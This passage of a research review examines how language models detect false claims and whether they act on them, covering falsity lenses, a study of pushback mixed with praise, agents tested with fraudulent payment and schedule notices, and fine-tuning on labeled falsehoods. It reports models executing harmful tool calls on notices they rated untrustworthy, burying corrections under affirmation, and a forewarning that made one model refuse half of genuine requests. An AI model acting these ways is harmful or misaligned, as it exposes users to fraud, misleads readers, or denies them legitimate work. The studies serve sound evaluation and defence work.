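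The trained models also averaged fewer falsity words for ordinary false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag, at 0.31 to 0.34 compared with 1.74 for the original model. Fitting a new lens to each trained model did not change the main result, which makes it less likely that training had simply stopped the old lens from working.

A low count is still weak evidence about any particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger pushed back on the model twice in conversation and compared each fact's count with how often the model stuck to it. After an extra round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, the count separated the facts the model always abandoned from the others with an AUC of 0.79. Without that round, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. They report average counts rather than error rates, so the lens remains untested as a filter.

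Learning a falsehood can also make a model worse at telling other real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. In models trained on documents about a single false fact, the average rose to 34.3%, while the figure for real things barely changed, from 94.6% to 96.3%. The model trained with the tag gave the invented things a probability of 11.6%.

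### Which falsehoods an internal filter can catch

A probe is most likely to help with false claims made by editing a fact that the model learned correctly, such as moving a familiar invention to the wrong country. It can also help with negated statements if its training included them. In both cases, the gain depends on how much information the probe can read from the model's internal state that the model's answers don't already reflect. For the assistants that Laubrock tested, the gain was modest on plain facts and close to zero on negated ones.

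If the model never learned the relevant facts, a probe is no better than the model at recognizing a false claim, such as an edited statement about an obscure language or an invented report of last week's council meeting. The probe may still score well on model-written reports of this kind by detecting their style.

Plausible falsehoods from the training data are the hardest to catch. If the model represents them just like true statements, the probe will reject them only as often as it rejects true ones. A probe that catches 77% of ordinary falsehoods and wrongly rejects 10% of true claims would catch only about 64% of all false claims if the model represented one in five of them as true. Lowering the probe's threshold enough to catch half of those learned falsehoods would also reject half of all true claims.

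## From judging a claim to acting on it

Most of the filters described so far produce a verdict, such as "false" or a low credibility rating. But people often ask a model to do something with a claim, such as find papers about it or pay the bill it mentions, without asking whether it is true. A model that would reject the claim if asked about it may still help as though it were true, so a filter can improve verdicts without making behavior safer.

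### Corrections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false and 895 true statements taken from multiple-choice exams. The statements covered the same material in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In one version, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers on it. Some requests also named a source, such as a textbook or a friend.

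Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the phrases in each response that disputed the statement (pushback) or endorsed it (affirmation). Pushback could be explicit, such as "is false", or indirect, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

Models generally pushed back less when the student or professor asked for help than when the user asked them to check a claim. The drop was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. All the models pushed back less on a statement attributed to a textbook than on the same statement attributed to a friend.

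Overall, 65.3% of the responses to students and professors contained pushback. But 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation, so nearly half of the responses that disputed the statement also endorsed or praised it. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses. In most models the affirmation usually came first, and the pushback took up only two or three lines in responses that averaged 47 lines.

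The 65.3% may understate how often the models gave correct information. The labeling rules counted only phrases that comment on the statement, such as "contrary to", and ignored technical content that contradicted it. If a student wrote that sunspots peak every hundred years, a response that recommended searching for "11-year solar cycle" without further comment would not count as pushback. A direct question about truth calls for an explicit verdict, so some of the drop may be a change in wording. The paper also doesn't report how often the models disputed true statements in each setting, so the drop could be a shift of criterion, a loss of discrimination or both.

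The researchers then tested whether readers noticed the corrections. They recruited 300 people, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese, and showed each person five responses about false statements. Depending on the group, the responses contained explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or only affirmation. People rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading the response. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers also asked them to pick the best search terms.

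Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, English speakers judged the statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of their final ratings and German speakers in 43.8%, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback lowered belief significantly. Nobody had predicted this, and with about 25 people per group in each language, it may be chance.

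Ordinary responses might correct readers even less often, because the researchers chose responses with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text. The experiment also included no true statements. ChatGPT's mistaken fact checks lowered belief in true headlines, so a blunter model would help readers only if it were usually right.

The researchers noticed that the Qwen models' written reasoning contained the word "wait" more than 95% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So they also tried a filter that made models begin their output with "Wait a minute", or a translation of it, on 500 of the students' and professors' requests for each model and language. This could increase pushback on false statements, and in English some models then pushed back as often as they did when asked directly. It also reduced the praise and hedging, but didn't always eliminate them.

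The researchers report that some of the gains came with more false positives, so they did test the filter on true statements. But they don't state the rates in the text, and whether the filter works depends on how much false positives rose. Suppose pushback on false statements rose from 65% to 80%. If pushback on true statements rose from 5% to 12%, d′ would stay at about 2.0, and the models would only be pushing back more often on everything. If pushback on true statements stayed at 5%, d′ would rise to about 2.5.

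### Acting on notices the model distrusts

A model that fails to correct a false claim leaves the reader misinformed, and if it has tools, it can also act on the claim. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models simulated tools for submitting web forms, sending payments and messages, and adding calendar events. They tested the models on the 196 deliberately false notices mentioned earlier and their genuine counterparts. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details and 117 concerned schedules, locations or procedures.

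In each trial, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice, for example by entering an account number and a one-time code in a web form. An action counted as harmful if the model made a complete tool call with the harmful content. For genuine notices, the same kind of tool call was the correct response.

If declining to act counts as rejecting the notice, the true-rejection rate is 100% minus the harmful rate, and the false-rejection rate is 100% minus the legitimate rate. The last two columns show these rates. Where a cell has two values, the second is the result with a forewarning.

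| Model | Harmful, no rating | Harmful, rating first | Legitimate, rating first | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% / 53% | 96% / 78% | 1.08 / 0.70 | 1.21 / 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% / 79% | 99% / 97% | 1.37 / 1.07 | 1.64 / 1.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% / 97% | 100% / 100% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% / 52% | 99% / 92% | 1.74 / 1.35 | 1.45 / 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% / 7% | 89% / 48% | 1.78 / 1.43 | 0.34 / −0.76 |

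Without a forewarning, the models often acted on notices they had just rated 3 or lower. Gemini did so 27% of the time, LLaMA 63%, Gemma-2-27B 67%, Gemma-2-9B 73% and Qwen 99%. In four of the five models, a higher rating made action more likely, but the models evidently had to distrust a notice much more to refuse to act on it than to call it untrustworthy.

Kanaan and colleagues tested two possible reasons, using these notices and real attacks. First, they changed the request so that the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion. Second, they added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to the notices. Average credibility fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.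 A direct instruction from the user therefore affected the models' behavior much more than the notice's credibility did.

Whether Gemini acted on a false notice also depended on the kind of harm involved. It refused every false request for payments or login details but acted on 48% of the other false notices, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.70 on average. A request to send a bank code to a stranger looks dangerous whether or not the story behind it is true, while a false schedule change doesn't.

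### Asking for a rating first

The rating question was meant to measure the models' judgment, but it also changed their behavior. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average (95% interval 13 to 18). The rise was 27 points for payments and login details and 7 points for the other notices. A safety test in which models always give a rating first would therefore overestimate how well they resist false notices in ordinary use.

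Asking for a rating may also be a good filter. A later test measured both error rates for two models, with and without the question, on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests. The question cut LLaMA's rate of harmful actions from 92.2% to 77.5% and Gemma-2-9B's from 93.6% to 86.8%, so both models still carried out most of the attacks. Both also still carried out 97.5% of the genuine requests. LLaMA's d′ rose from 0.54 to 1.20 and Gemma's from 0.44 to 0.84. Each figure comes from a single run, but there is no sign that the models stopped more attacks by refusing more of everything.

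### What the forewarning changed

The forewarning told the models that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee payments are common in fraud, and told them to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message, it significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Two longer prebunks with generated examples did no better on any model.

With the forewarning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. Its criterion dropped by 1.10, and its d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43. If Gemini had become more reluctant with no change in d′, it could have cut harmful actions to 7% and still carried out 62% of the genuine requests.

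The lower d′ doesn't prove that the forewarning made Gemini worse at telling the notices apart. With 196 notices of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 0.44, slightly more than the change itself. But d′ also fell by 0.30 to 0.39 in the three other models for which it can be calculated, which makes chance alone less convincing as an explanation. Unequal widths are a better explanation, because a shift of criterion alone can lower d′ when the slope is below 1. A slope of about 0.72 would put both of Gemini's results on the same ROC curve, as would a slope of about 0.6 for LLaMA and Gemma-2-27B. Either way, the forewarning made the models act less often without making them better at choosing when to act.

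Yet the same forewarning improved discrimination in all five models, as measured by the AUC of their credibility ratings. An experimenter who looked only at those ratings, or only at harmful actions, would have reported an improvement and missed that Gemini had stopped doing much of its job.

The instruction to verify may explain much of the lost work. None of the four tools could look anything up or contact an official, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would have had to decline even genuine requests. With the same warning, a model might lose less work if it could check a notice with the organization that supposedly sent it.

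If false notices make up 5% of 10,000 requests, the forewarning would prevent 110 of Gemini's 145 harmful actions. It would also make Gemini refuse 3,895 more genuine requests, about 35 for each harmful action prevented. A bank might accept that many refusals for large transfers if a person reviewed them, but few people would want an assistant that ignores half their email.

An earlier, smaller experiment in the same work shows that two models can respond very differently to the same text. It used 20 false claims with five attempts at each. With nothing added, LLaMA acted on 52% of the false claims and 79% of the genuine requests. A forewarning lowered these rates to 20% and 44%, and a prebunk with one worked example lowered them to 32% and 60%. LLaMA's d′ changed little, from 0.76 to 0.69 with the forewarning and 0.72 with the worked example, so both additions shifted almost only the criterion.

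The worked example seems to have improved Gemma-2-27B's discrimination. Its rate of harmful actions fell from 77% to 23%, while its rate of legitimate ones fell only from 98% to 90%, which raised its d′ from 1.31 to 2.02. But the example did no better than the plain forewarning on Gemma-2-9B and did worse on LLaMA. It also resembled one of the test items, although Gemma had never acted on that item anyway.

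### Training on labeled falsehoods

Training can link a claim directly to a response. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", or fine-tuning a model on falsehoods that are labeled as false and paired with corrections. They recommend that falsehoods make up 5% to 10% of the training text.

As a demonstration, they trained GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, on 500 fact-checked falsehoods with short refutations, mixed with a small set of truthful questions and answers. Asked about the health benefits of drinking bleach, the original model listed several, while the trained model answered that bleach is poisonous. The share of truthful responses to questions containing misinformation rose from 60% to 78%. (The paper calls this an absolute gain of nearly 30%, but it is 18 points, or 30% in relative terms.)

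Raza and colleagues don't report how often the trained model rejected true claims. They acknowledge that it might reject a true statement that resembles a falsehood from training, and they suggest that the small dose reduces this risk. Their closest test is accuracy on general questions, which barely changed, from 85% to 84%. But a model can answer such questions well and still reject a surprising true claim from a user. Many of the trained model's remaining errors on the misinformation questions were overly cautious refusals, which is a reason to measure directly how often it rejects true claims.

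The demonstration also compares the trained model only with the original one. The set of truthful questions and answers could have produced some of the gain by itself. A second model trained only on that set would have shown how much the falsehoods added.

Kanaan and colleagues included such a control. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to respond to 249 false notices with a fixed refusal and to 249 genuine ones with the requested action. One false notice announced that a university was closing and that students had to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. that day. Its genuine counterpart invited students to register for a volunteer fair. The control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only.

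The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests. The attacks came from fact-checkers' archives and fraudulent text messages. Each cell gives the value for the original model, the control and the model trained on both kinds of notice. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates over the three runs.

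| Model | Rating first? | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Yes | 77.5% / 97.2% / 27.3% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 96.6% | 1.20 / 0.66 / 2.43 |
| LLaMA | No | 92.2% / 97.9% / 70.9% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 99.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 / 1.91 |
| Gemma | Yes | 86.8% / 98.7% / 15.5% | 97.5% / 99.3% / 83.9% | 0.84 / 0.23 / 2.01 |
| Gemma | No | 93.6% / 98.7% / 43.8% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 99.0% | 0.44 / 0.35 / 2.48 |

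With the rating question, training on both kinds of notice reduced harmful actions by 70 points in LLaMA and 83 points in Gemma, compared with the controls. Legitimate actions fell by about 3 points in LLaMA and by 15 in Gemma. Discrimination improved greatly in both models, which none of the forewarnings in the main experiment achieved.

The comparison with the controls isolates the effect of the false notices, but it exaggerates what a developer would gain, because training on genuine requests alone made the models more willing to carry out almost anything. A developer who replaced the original LLaMA with the trained one would see harmful actions fall by 50 points with the rating question and 21 points without it.

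The training conversations didn't include a rating question, so an unfamiliar format can't explain why the protection was weaker without one. One untested explanation is that the question makes the model assess whether the notice is credible, and the training makes it more likely to refuse when it judges that the notice isn't.

Protection also weakened differently in the two models. Without the question, Gemma carried out more attacks but also almost all of the genuine requests. Its criterion moved toward acting, from about 0 to 1.09, and its d′ rose, so there was no sign of worse discrimination. LLaMA's d′ fell from 2.43 to 1.91, so it seems to have lost some discrimination as well.

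LLaMA's result without the question also varied a lot between training runs. Its rate of harmful actions averaged 27 points below the control's, but three runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval based on them goes from a 62-point fall to an 8-point rise. More test attacks wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the training. A developer who trained the model once might get strong protection or almost none, and would have to test that particular model to find out.

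Adding a prebunk to the trained models cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% in LLaMA and 7.4% in Gemma, but legitimate actions also fell, to 76.0% and 71.6%. Gemma's d′ stayed at about 2.0, so the prebunk only made it more reluctant to act. LLaMA's d′ fell to 1.84. Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining the prebunk with training.

The gain in discrimination may be smaller outside this test. The attacks were real messages that the models hadn't trained on, but the genuine notices were written by models, using the same kind of process as the notices in training. The trained models may have partly learned to recognize that style, or to refuse anything with an urgent deadline. Universities and banks do send urgent messages, and those are harder to judge than a notice about a volunteer fair. Testing the models on real notices about same-day deadlines would show how many they now refuse.
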